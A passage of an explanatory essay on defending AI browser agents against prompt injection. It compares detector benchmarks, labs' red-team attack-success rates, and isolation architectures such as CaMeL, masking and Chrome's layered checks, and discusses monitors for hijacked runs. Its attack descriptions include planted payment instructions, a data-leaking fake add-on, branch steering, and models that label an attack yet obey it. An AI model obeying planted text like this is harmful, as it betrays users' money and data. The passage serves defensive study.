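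The attacks in that benchmark were synthetic. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept most of them and added a much larger set of injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and the team kept pages that received at least four of the six votes. They then rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy, left the injection unchanged, and made an otherwise identical copy of each page without the injection. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, 32,187 of them with injections found in use. Those injections were all on pages that an agent had opened, unlike the planted text that Google and Unit 42 found by searching the web.

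The clean twins help in training too. If attacked and clean pages come from different sources, a detector may learn to tell the sources apart and never learn what an attack looks like. The team's new detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, learns by minimising this quantity for each pair:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean twin, and f is the detector's score, which should be high for an attack. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the detector becomes more confident in a wrong label. The last term adds a penalty unless the attacked page scores higher than its twin by about a margin m. λ is that term's weight, and softplus is a smooth version of "zero if negative, otherwise unchanged".

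The results below are for pages in HTML, the code used to write web pages. Half of the 18,350 test pages contained an attack, so the share of missed attacks can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Detector | F1 | Clean pages wrongly flagged | Attacks missed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 3% |
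| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 20% |

The large general models either raised many false alarms or missed many attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did neither, although it is very small by current standards. It costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, while the large models cost between $19 and $181. Part of its lead is to be expected, because it trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection and the other models had only a written prompt.

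BrowseSafe-Guard performs worse when a page arrives in another format. Many agents read pages as simplified text, such as Markdown, and on Markdown it wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean pages. A companion detector for screenshots wrongly flagged 6.1%. Detection rates on Markdown fell by about 4 points for blunt commands to ignore previous instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for subtler attacks, such as text that poses as the user's preferences. *WAInjectBench*, another benchmark for web agents, also found that detectors work well against explicit attacks but poorly against subtle ones.

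Chen and colleagues' data collection also gives a rough idea of how a classifier performs in use. The classifier already running in the browser agent had flagged about 603,000 pages. Only 58,036 pages passed the vote, and those included pages from a second source, so by that standard no more than about one in ten of the classifier's warnings was correct.

The team also found that a model can recognise an attack and obey it anyway. They asked fifteen models to label pages and, in a separate run, to carry out a task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had labelled the page as an attack when asked. This is a good argument for a separate classifier, because an agent carrying out a task doesn't reliably use its ability to recognise attacks.

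### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic publishes the most detailed results for browser agents. Its November 2025 test is now mainly of historical interest. It used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and in 1.4% when Anthropic added its newest safeguards. The company said even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

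The July 2026 test of Opus 5 had a different design. Professional red teamers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios that the models had not seen in training, and software checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached. Each scenario allowed ten attempts. Anthropic made sure the model always saw the planted text, so the rates measure attack success after exposure, not how often a user would encounter an attack.

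The safeguarded version used auto mode, in which probes inspect incoming material for planted instructions and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. The table gives results for models that reason at length before they act.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
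|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

A scenario counts as breached if any of its ten attempts succeeded. Opus 5's 3.70% is about 48 successes out of 1,290 attempts, all within 11 scenarios, so an attack that worked on it succeeded about four times in ten on average. Sonnet 5 had about 12 successes spread over 9 scenarios, which suggests occasional lapses.

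The attackers, the number of attempts and the software around the model all changed between the test of the older Opus 4.5 and the July test of Opus 4.8, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% doesn't show that the model got worse. Within the July test, the drop from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 is strong evidence that a model can become much harder to hijack. General ability doesn't explain the drop, since Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger than Opus 5 in several areas, did nearly as badly as Opus 4.8. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Without it, Opus 4.8's rate fell to 17.8%, and Opus 5's rose slightly to 4.30%.

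The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had zero breaches only with auto mode on, a weaker claim than its headline makes. Mythos 5 also fell to zero with auto mode, from 29.7%, so the safeguards achieved more there than the model's own resistance did. Even if the 129 scenarios tested are a fair sample of real attacks, zero breaches are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

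Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used in the test, always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. The published browser results don't include the setting with probes but no auto mode, so they don't give the attack success rate for someone who uses Cowork that way. Probes alone may not be enough, since in Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a whole computer, they reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% of attempts to 5.11%. The browser results also cover only attacks, so they don't show how often auto mode blocks a payment that the user wanted.

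Newer models have since replaced these. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 makes the weaker claim that it did similarly or better on every injection test reported. The card also says that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated, so resistance to prompt injection and refusal of harmful requests don't necessarily improve together.

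Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards against misuse in Fable. Opus 5's results cannot substitute for theirs, because results in the July test ranged from under 1% to almost 30% among models from the same company and generation.

### Figures from other companies

OpenAI's December post describes its method in detail but gives no rates. Google's account of Chrome's defences, by Parker, mostly describes the system's design, including a second model that checks planned actions. Meta has released tools for other developers, such as PromptGuard 2, a family of small open classifiers. None of these can be compared with Anthropic's 3.70%.

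The system card for Opus 5 compares models from several companies on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic cautions that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable, because people had developed the attacks partly against that model. The other companies' models may also have had extra safeguards, while Anthropic tested its own without them.

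Two figures for the same model can measure different things, even in a single paper. In *BrowseSafe++*, Sonnet 5 labelled a page as an attack and then followed the injection on 19.7% of pages. Another language model judged whether it had followed the injection. In a different experiment in the paper, which used a fixed check for a defined result, the original injections achieved the attacker's goal against Sonnet 5 on only 2.05% of tasks. An agent can follow part of an injected instruction without achieving the attacker's goal.

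### Laboratories that test themselves

Anthropic chose the scenarios, hired the attackers, decided what counted as success, and sells the product that did well. It could have unintentionally trained its models for the kind of attack its own testers write. Anthropic says it needs its own adaptive tests because Claude models have reached the ceiling on most public benchmarks. It has also published some embarrassing figures, including those for Mythos 5. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but the tests could still be too narrow.

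Anthropic uses some outside help in testing. Gray Swan supplied the automated attacker for Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, though the browser test was internal. Earlier system cards reported results from a public bounty that paid outsiders for successful attacks on the latest model. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when Anthropic released the model.

Claims about a model's resistance can also go further than the published results support. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). That fits the Gray Swan benchmark, but Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser test without safeguards.

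The security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a file that looked like a harmless add-on for Cowork, and got Claude to send out private data through an address that Cowork trusted. VentureBeat reports that this worked against both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. The attack shows that an attacker can choose a route the laboratory's tests didn't cover, though one success doesn't contradict a low average rate of successful attacks.

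Perplexity's researchers provide a more direct comparison, because they attacked Sonnet 5 too. With up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injection after each failure, they succeeded on 30.7% of 1,024 tasks. In Anthropic's test, attackers with ten attempts breached 9 of 129 scenarios, or 7%. Much of the gap may come from the attackers' goals. Perplexity's attacks succeeded on 7.9% of tasks where the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message, and on 40.6% of tasks where it only had to give a false answer. The two tests are too different for the similarity between 7% and 7.9% to mean much, but Perplexity's result suggests that Anthropic's low rate for Sonnet 5 was not only the result of lenient testing. Perplexity also has a stake in its results, since it sells a browser and tested its own detector on its own benchmark.

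*Building Browser Agents* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that defences of this kind make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any class of attack, and that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking. That standard seems too strict for paying a €240 invoice, since people already pay bills by methods that fraudsters sometimes defeat. It is easier to defend for an account that holds someone's savings, where a single failure could be ruinous.

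### What training would do for Ana

In variant A, the planted text tells the assistant to send €900 to a stranger. Training is well suited to stopping this attack because the instruction comes from an email, conflicts with Ana's request and asks for something she never mentioned. A model that ranks instructions by source should ignore it, and a classifier can look for the command. If both fail, a safeguard like auto mode's second layer could still block the payment.

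OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions, because planted text can more easily steer an agent when the request is vague. Ana's request already names one invoice and one amount. OpenAI also recommends that users look carefully at any confirmation the assistant shows them. In variant A, the stranger's name and the €900 would be easy for Ana to notice there.

Variant B contains only a false notice of a new account number, with no instruction, so instruction ranking doesn't help much. Spotlighting would mark both the false number and the genuine invoice as untrusted.

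The published success rates are of little use for judging this case. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction in a tool's results, and *BrowseSafe++* selected its pages by a vote on whether they contained an instruction that redirects the agent. A plain false statement about a bank account fits neither description. The nearest evidence is Perplexity's finding that Sonnet 5 was about five times as likely to give a false answer as to take a false action. Paying the wrong account is an action, but the assistant would take it because it had accepted a false statement.

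Developers could also train an assistant to treat a change of bank details as a warning sign, as companies teach their finance staff to do. The assistant would then also stop when a supplier really had changed banks, but that delay is a minor inconvenience when a payment is hard to reverse. However, if the only record of the plumber's account is in the inbox, a better-trained model can warn the user that the new number is unconfirmed but can't find out whose account it is.

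## The case for isolating untrusted text

Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but nobody can predict which text it will still obey. Supporters of context isolation therefore design agents as if the attack had already worked. In their designs, the component that chooses actions either never sees untrusted content or works in a way that the content cannot steer.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that once a model has taken in untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that an attacker whose text enters a model's context controls everything the model then writes. This is too pessimistic about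 the best current models, since Opus 5 resisted about 96% of the attempts in Anthropic's browser test without any safeguards. But if a system stays safe even under that assumption, its safety doesn't depend on how well the model was trained.

Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a high rate of resistance is not enough, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Attackers look for the remaining 1%, and a website that stopped only 99% of SQL injections would soon be breached.

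Willison has argued for isolation since 2023. The Google DeepMind researchers behind CaMeL, the best-known isolation design, share his view, as do Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose employers include IBM, Google and ETH Zurich. Trail of Bits blames inadequate isolation for the flaws it found in agentic browsers. Chrome's security team accepts part of the argument. Its planning model reads web pages, but components that don't read them check its decisions.

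### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If Ana asks for a summary of the plumber's email, the privileged model handles her request without reading the email, and the quarantined model writes the summary.

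1. The controller gives Ana's request to the privileged model, which asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name, such as $EMAIL. It gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $EMAIL. The controller inserts the real text and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $SUMMARY, and the privileged model asks it to show $SUMMARY to Ana.

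An instruction planted in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's answer directly only if the controller can check it against a fixed list of allowed answers, such as "invoice" and "not an invoice".

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A planted instruction could also add a deceptive request to the summary, such as one telling Ana to copy some text into a malicious website.

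The CaMeL researchers later found another weakness. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the requested document to the attacker, even though it never read the planted text. In the terms used for Ana's payment, the two-model pattern stops an attacker from replacing the task but not from altering a detail of it.

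Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including this one. Each gives up some flexibility, and most leave an attacker some influence.

| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a call |
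| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | Change a value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance | Change a value |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Not applicable: the pattern addresses attacks in the prompt |

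Ana's errand rules out the action selector, because the assistant has to use what it finds in the invoice.

### CaMeL: a plan, labels and a policy

CaMeL is a code-then-execute design that adds a defence against altered values. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Ana's request to pay the plumber's €240 invoice, the program might look like this:

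```
email   = find_email("plumber's invoice, pipe repair")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
make_payment(to=account, amount=240, currency="EUR")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may see it, and CaMeL calls this label a capability. The number 240 is labeled as coming from Ana. The email is labeled as coming from outside, and so is the account number, because the quarantined model extracted it from the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might always allow inbox searches but require the account number for a payment to come from a trusted source. If the check fails, CaMeL can refuse the call or ask Ana.

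*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system needs both the policy and the labels because who holds authority and where content came from are separate questions. Ana has authority over her account and has delegated one payment. Whoever wrote the account number in the email has no authority over her money, even though the number ends up in a payment she authorised.

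Variant A, the €900 payment to a stranger, fails. The program contains one payment of €240, and nothing in the email can add another or raise the amount. The attacker could still try to make the quarantined model return the stranger's account number. If that worked and no policy stopped it, Ana would lose €240 instead of €900. If she had asked the assistant to pay "whatever the plumber is charging", the amount would also have come from the email, and the attacker could have changed both the amount and the account number.

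In variant B, the attacker doesn't need to deceive the quarantined model, which correctly extracts the account number from a false notice. Only a strict enough policy can stop the program from paying that account. A rule that accepts account numbers from known suppliers' emails would allow the payment if the attacker had broken into the plumber's mailbox. A rule that accepts only payees already saved at Ana's bank, or numbers she types herself, would block it. The stricter rule would also block her first payment to any honest tradesperson until she approved it, and her approval would help only if the request showed her something she could check.

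Someone has to write and update these rules, which the CaMeL researchers list among the system's main limitations. They also warn that people who are constantly asked for approval may start to approve everything. Willison, who works on application security, admits he struggles with such policies himself.

CaMeL also helps privacy. The company that runs the privileged model receives Ana's request but not her emails or bank records, and a smaller quarantined model could run on her own computer.

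### The cost in unfinished tasks

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces the results published by CaMeL's own researchers. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL to compare it with their own designs.

| Source of the result | Tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
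|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's researchers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 0 of 144 | 52.8% |
| CaMeL's researchers, with o4-mini | Banking | 1 of 144 | 62.5% |
| *Kairos*, with GPT-4.1 and policies on | Banking | 0% | 36.1%, while under attack |
| *SecureClaw* | All four kinds | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |

The security results agree closely, but the completion rates vary more, partly because of the planning model. CaMeL completed 74.3% of travel tasks with o4-mini but only 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Kairos* and *SecureClaw* also benefit if CaMeL looks restrictive, and *SecureClaw* ran it through an adapter that may not have suited it.

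CaMeL's policy checks also reduce the number of tasks it completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks (37.5%) with the checks on, close to the result in *Kairos*. The paper's own system, Randori, completed roughly twice as many with its checks always on, about as many as CaMeL did without policies. CaMeL's lower completion rate is a problem for Ana, because it needs its policies to stop variant B. Randori's result suggests that a better design can recover much of the loss, although this result also comes from the team that built the system.

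Progent takes a looser approach, restricting an agent's tool calls but letting the agent keep reading untrusted text. In the *Kairos* banking test, it completed 74.3% of tasks under attack, about twice CaMeL's share, but 8.3% of attacks succeeded.

*The Same Zero* (2026) tested a simple form of isolation in which the model chooses the tools it will need in advance and the system turns off the rest. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its work. With no defence, the same agent completed 86.6%, and just 4.3% of attacks succeeded.

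Those figures cover only four stock families of attack, and the 4.3% could rise with better ones, though someone might reasonably prefer the undefended agent based on them. The paper also tested a defence that only adds warnings to the model's prompt. It let no attacks through in the researchers' own test environment, but let through 1.9% on AgentDojo. A zero that depends on the model's behaviour may not hold in a different test. CaMeL's zero for added actions should hold however the attack is worded, because the planner never reads it.

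An assistant that divides work among several agents would fail a few more tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL substantially reduced task completion, and that also protecting the messages between agents generally caused a modest further drop.

### Chrome's layered design

Google used some of these ideas in Chrome, where the Gemini model can browse on a user's behalf. Parker describes the design as partly inspired by the two-model pattern and CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's planning model reads the page before it chooses an action, so planted text can reach it. Chrome therefore limits where the planner can act and uses a model that hasn't read the page to check each action.

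| Layer | Purpose | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of sites | Restrict the agent to sites that matter for the task, some to read only and others to click and type on as well | A model judges relevance; the browser enforces the result |
| User Alignment Critic | Veto actions that don't serve the user's goal | A model that receives only metadata about the action |
| Page classifier | Look for planted instructions on every page | A model |
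| Address check | Stop the agent from hiding private data in a web address it has written | A fixed rule that allows only known public addresses |
| Sensitive sites | Ask the user before opening a bank's or medical site | A fixed list |
| Saved passwords | Ask the user before signing in; the model has no direct access to the password | The browser asks when the agent needs a saved password |
| Payments and messages | Ask the user before a consequential step, or hand the step over | Partly a model, which Google was still improving |

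When the planner proposes a new site, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The gating function doesn't read web content, so text on a page can't cause it to admit another site. The browser can then withhold anything outside the permitted set, including adverts embedded in a permitted page. While the planner works on a page, the classifier checks it in parallel and can block actions based on text that it flags. The critic reviews each proposed action. If the critic rejects one, the planner has to try again and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

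The fixed rules work the same way no matter how persuasive the planted text is. The critic and the gating function can still make mistakes, but an attacker can only cause them indirectly, through the planner's proposals. The page classifier is less protected because it reads the attacker's text.

Ana's errand needs both her webmail and her bank, so the gating function would have to admit both. The critic should veto variant A, because a €900 payment to a stranger doesn't match her request. In variant B, only the account number is wrong, and the critic would have nothing to compare it with even if the metadata included it. Chrome would ask Ana before opening the bank's site, but there would be no payment for her to inspect yet. That leaves the confirmation before payment, which Parker describes as something the agent "will try to" do.

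Google had not built all of this when it announced the design in December 2025. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, and had no separate set of read-only sites. Google planned to adjust the gating after seeing how people used it. The layers did not stop Zenity's attacks on Gemini in Chrome in August 2026.

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that doesn't rely on a model. The browser would list every origin whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere while the list was empty, only to the listed origin once there was one, and nowhere once there were two or more. The rule is simple to check and would prevent many leaks. It would also stop the assistant from finishing Ana's errand as soon as it had read both her webmail and her bank's page. As a quicker fix, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent in a separate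 browser without the user's logins, but it acknowledges that this removes much of the convenience people want from these products.

### "The agent has to read the page"

CaMeL's program for Ana relies on a tool called make_payment, which always does the same thing, so a planner can use it without looking at anything. A browser agent mostly uses clicks and keystrokes instead. A click might open a menu or submit a payment, depending on what is under the pointer, and an agent that can't see the page can't tell which it will do. This is the main objection to isolation for browsers, and researchers published several answers to it in 2026.

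In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (January 2026) kept the planner from seeing the screen and had it plan for every situation it could foresee. As the plan runs, a quarantined vision model finds the buttons and answers questions such as "is a cookie banner visible?" The answers determine which of several prewritten branches the plan follows. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

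The design, often called CaMeL-CUA (for "computer-use agent"), was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the isolated version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The 28% figure is the relevant one for payments, because a failed attempt may already have sent money.

The design also left agents open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can make an advert look like a cookie banner, so that the agent takes the branch for closing banners and clicks the advert. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could also misdirect a click without changing the branch. The agent's plan was to upvote a forum post. In four of five runs, planted content made the vision model return the position of another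 post's downvote button, and the agent clicked it even though the program ran exactly as written.

Nikolić and colleagues show the planner a page with the untrusted parts hidden. A page's underlying structure usually shows which regions hold comments, reviews or messages, so software can replace those regions with labelled placeholders. The agent can query a quarantined model about a hidden region, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built sites, one of them a bank, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without this protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the attacks succeeded. When a task needs free text, such as a description of a problem, the user must approve it first.

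Masking works only if the software hides the right regions. Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label pages from Booking, Reddit and GitLab (a site for software projects), and it missed 0% to 8.5% of the groups of elements. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tested the method with two other models on 115 captured pages. They counted individual items instead of groups and found that the method left 37% to 44% of untrusted free text visible. Their own system, SA-CUA, hides everything by default and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. It left no untrusted free text visible, but it also hid more than half of the trusted content.

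Secure-CUA combines masking with a small new program for each step. The planner sees the masked page and writes a program that fixes in advance the questions about the hidden regions and the permitted uses of the answers. A separate model finds the button on the same masked page, which blocks the downvote trick. Because the agent plans again at every step, it can adapt to pages it did not foresee.

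A more radical answer is for the agent to run a program written in advance instead of clicking through pages. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, examined 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of common kinds of website. They judged that a planner could write such a program for every task if each site offered a complete and trustworthy set of tools. Most sites don't. For example, the forum in WebArena has built-in tools for only a third of its tasks.

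In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), Chow, Zhu and colleagues built the missing tools by hand for four sites. Their agent, Baya, writes and tests its program before it contacts the live site. If the program fails, Baya can revise it up to three times, using only error messages that contain no content from the site. Baya can't handle a request such as "do whatever my boss's email says", because the email containing the instructions is untrusted.

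### Security and completion together

Each pair of figures in the table gives the ordinary agent's result first and the isolated agent's second. The results from Seip and colleagues are for the model Qwen3.8-27B. In those results, an attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL-CUA, 65 tasks with planted instructions (Seip and colleagues) | 46.2% → 0% | 95.4% → 18.5% |
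| SA-CUA, the same 65 tasks | 46.2% → 0% | 95.4% → 86.2% |
| SA-CUA, 78 tasks with swapped values | 43.6% → 0% | 53.4% → 50.9% |
| SA-CUA, 36 OSWorld tasks without attacks | Not applicable | 58.3% → 30.6% |
| Secure-CUA, 400 WebArena tasks without attacks | Not applicable | 55.1% → 53.6% |
| Baya, 84 attacks and 581 separate WebArena tasks | 25.5% → 0% | 55.1% → 77.8% |

CaMeL-CUA also did badly in the Secure-CUA test, completing 13.2% of tasks. Two teams have now found that planning everything in advance fails on most browser work. The newer designs reduce task completion much less, and Baya completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, partly because it had better tools. When Chow and colleagues gave an ordinary agent the same tools, it completed 66.7% of the tasks, but 16.2% of attacks succeeded.

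These results partly answer the objection, because an agent has to see the page's controls but can often do without the text strangers put there. They also depend on preparation that no consumer product could yet assume. People wrote Secure-CUA's masking rules and Baya's tools by hand, for a few sites that didn't change. The proof of Secure-CUA's security assumes that the rules hide everything an attacker can write. The isolated agents were also slower. Baya averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for a browser-only agent, and Secure-CUA took about three times as long as its unprotected counterpart.

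Most of these designs guarantee only that planted text can't add actions. Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that change the outcome of the user's own task, which is what variant B does. Nikolić and colleagues concede that an attacker could make the quarantined model return a wrong value of the right type, or choose the wrong item from a list. This would happen if the assistant mistook a fake invoice for the plumber's.

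SA-CUA is the exception. Before a hidden value can affect an important action, the system works out what the value should be, or what it must match, from trusted sources such as the user's request or contact book. Ordinary software then checks the hidden value against that expectation. The expectation doesn't depend on the hidden value, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't choose what passes. In the tests with swapped values, some attacks used an email address that closely resembled a colleague's, and SA-CUA accepted none of them. It still failed to finish about half of those tasks, much like the unprotected agent, but its failures did no harm.

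Seip and colleagues also gave ten of their hardest attacks to Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, which no isolated design in the table came close to doing. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a true failure rate of one in four. Two of the attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5. Both were emails from a lookalike sender, and the model sent a sales report to the impostor.

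SA-CUA's check would catch variant B if Ana had paid the plumber before. On a first payment, the check would have no trusted record to compare the account number with, so the assistant would have to leave the payment to Ana. Seip and colleagues describe the same limit for a shopper who wants a laptop that meets a condition only the seller can confirm.

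## The case for detecting a change of intent

Training and isolation both try to keep planted text from changing what an agent does. Supporters of detection expect some injections to succeed anyway, so they look for the change in the agent's behaviour. However an attacker disguises the planted text, Ana's assistant has to act before the attacker can take her money, and the harness can log every action it takes.

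In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) describe the pattern they expect to find in that log. The run starts normally, the agent reads planted text, and its later steps serve the attacker's goal. In variant A, the assistant searches the inbox, opens the plumber's email and sets up a €900 payment to a stranger. A monitor that compares the last step with Ana's request has a good chance of catching this, even if the planted text is unlike that in earlier attacks.

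### What a detector has to decide

A definition from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, covers most of these systems. Slightly simplified, the state of a run after t steps is:

Sₜ = (u, c₁, a₁, c₂, a₂, …, cₜ, aₜ)

Here u is the user's request, each c is the outside content the agent read before a step, and each a is the action it then chose. The detector is a function D evaluated at every step, with D(Sₜ) = 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. An alarm can stop a payment if the harness runs D before it carries out aₜ, but if D runs on a finished log, it can only report the payment afterward.

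Researchers disagree about what should count as a correct alarm. Wang and colleagues want an alarm whenever the content includes a malicious instruction, while Pinjari and Saint-Germain want one only if the agent obeyed it. Current models resist most planted instructions, so alarms under the first definition could interrupt many errands that were going well, though they would also warn the user that someone was trying to attack them.

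A detector's detection rate is the share of hijacked runs that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other runs that do. Raising the score needed to trigger an alarm lowers both rates. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run that was not hijacked. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

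### Signals inside the model

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for the change inside the model, before it produced any answer. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team's system, TaskTracker, records the activations once after the model has processed the user's request, and again after it has processed the outside text as well. It then calculates the difference:

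Δ = Act(request + outside text) − Act(request)

Δ should look different when the model has picked up a second task from the outside text than when it has taken the text as information. A simple classifier learns to tell the two apart.

The team made more than 500,000 examples by inserting extra tasks into ordinary paragraphs. They trained the classifier only on harmless insertions, such as trivia questions, but included malicious requests in the test. AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models. On one of them, the classifier could also distinguish an instruction to answer a question from a sentence that only mentioned the same question. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents and synthetic emails, AUROC fell to 0.934. Retraining on similar material raised it to 0.989.

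TaskTracker gave similar readings whether or not the model obeyed the planted task, so it would also flag attacks that the model resisted. Attention Tracker, another early method, measures how much weight the model gives to different parts of its context. It looks for a shift of weight from the original instruction to the planted one, according to *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues object that a planted instruction doesn't always draw attention away from the user's task.

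Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from another usually doesn't have. They are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still work on the idea. Pinjari and Saint-Germain mention newer probes that scored an AUROC above 0.90 on eight models, and also a study which found that near-perfect scores can come from irrelevant differences in the test data.

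### A second model that checks each action

Most later detectors compare the agent's visible behaviour with the user's request. *The Task Shield* (2024) used a language model to pick out the instructions in a conversation and score whether each instruction and tool call contributed to the user's goals. The paper warned that a weaker model might score them inaccurately and that an attacker could target the scoring model itself. Chrome's User Alignment Critic uses a related method.

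AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far. The model decides whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested it with two models on recorded runs. They gave the models the tools' names and the values the agent entered, but not the text the tools returned, so planted text could reach the models only if the agent copied it into an action.

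| Checking model | Recorded runs | Hijacked runs flagged | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |

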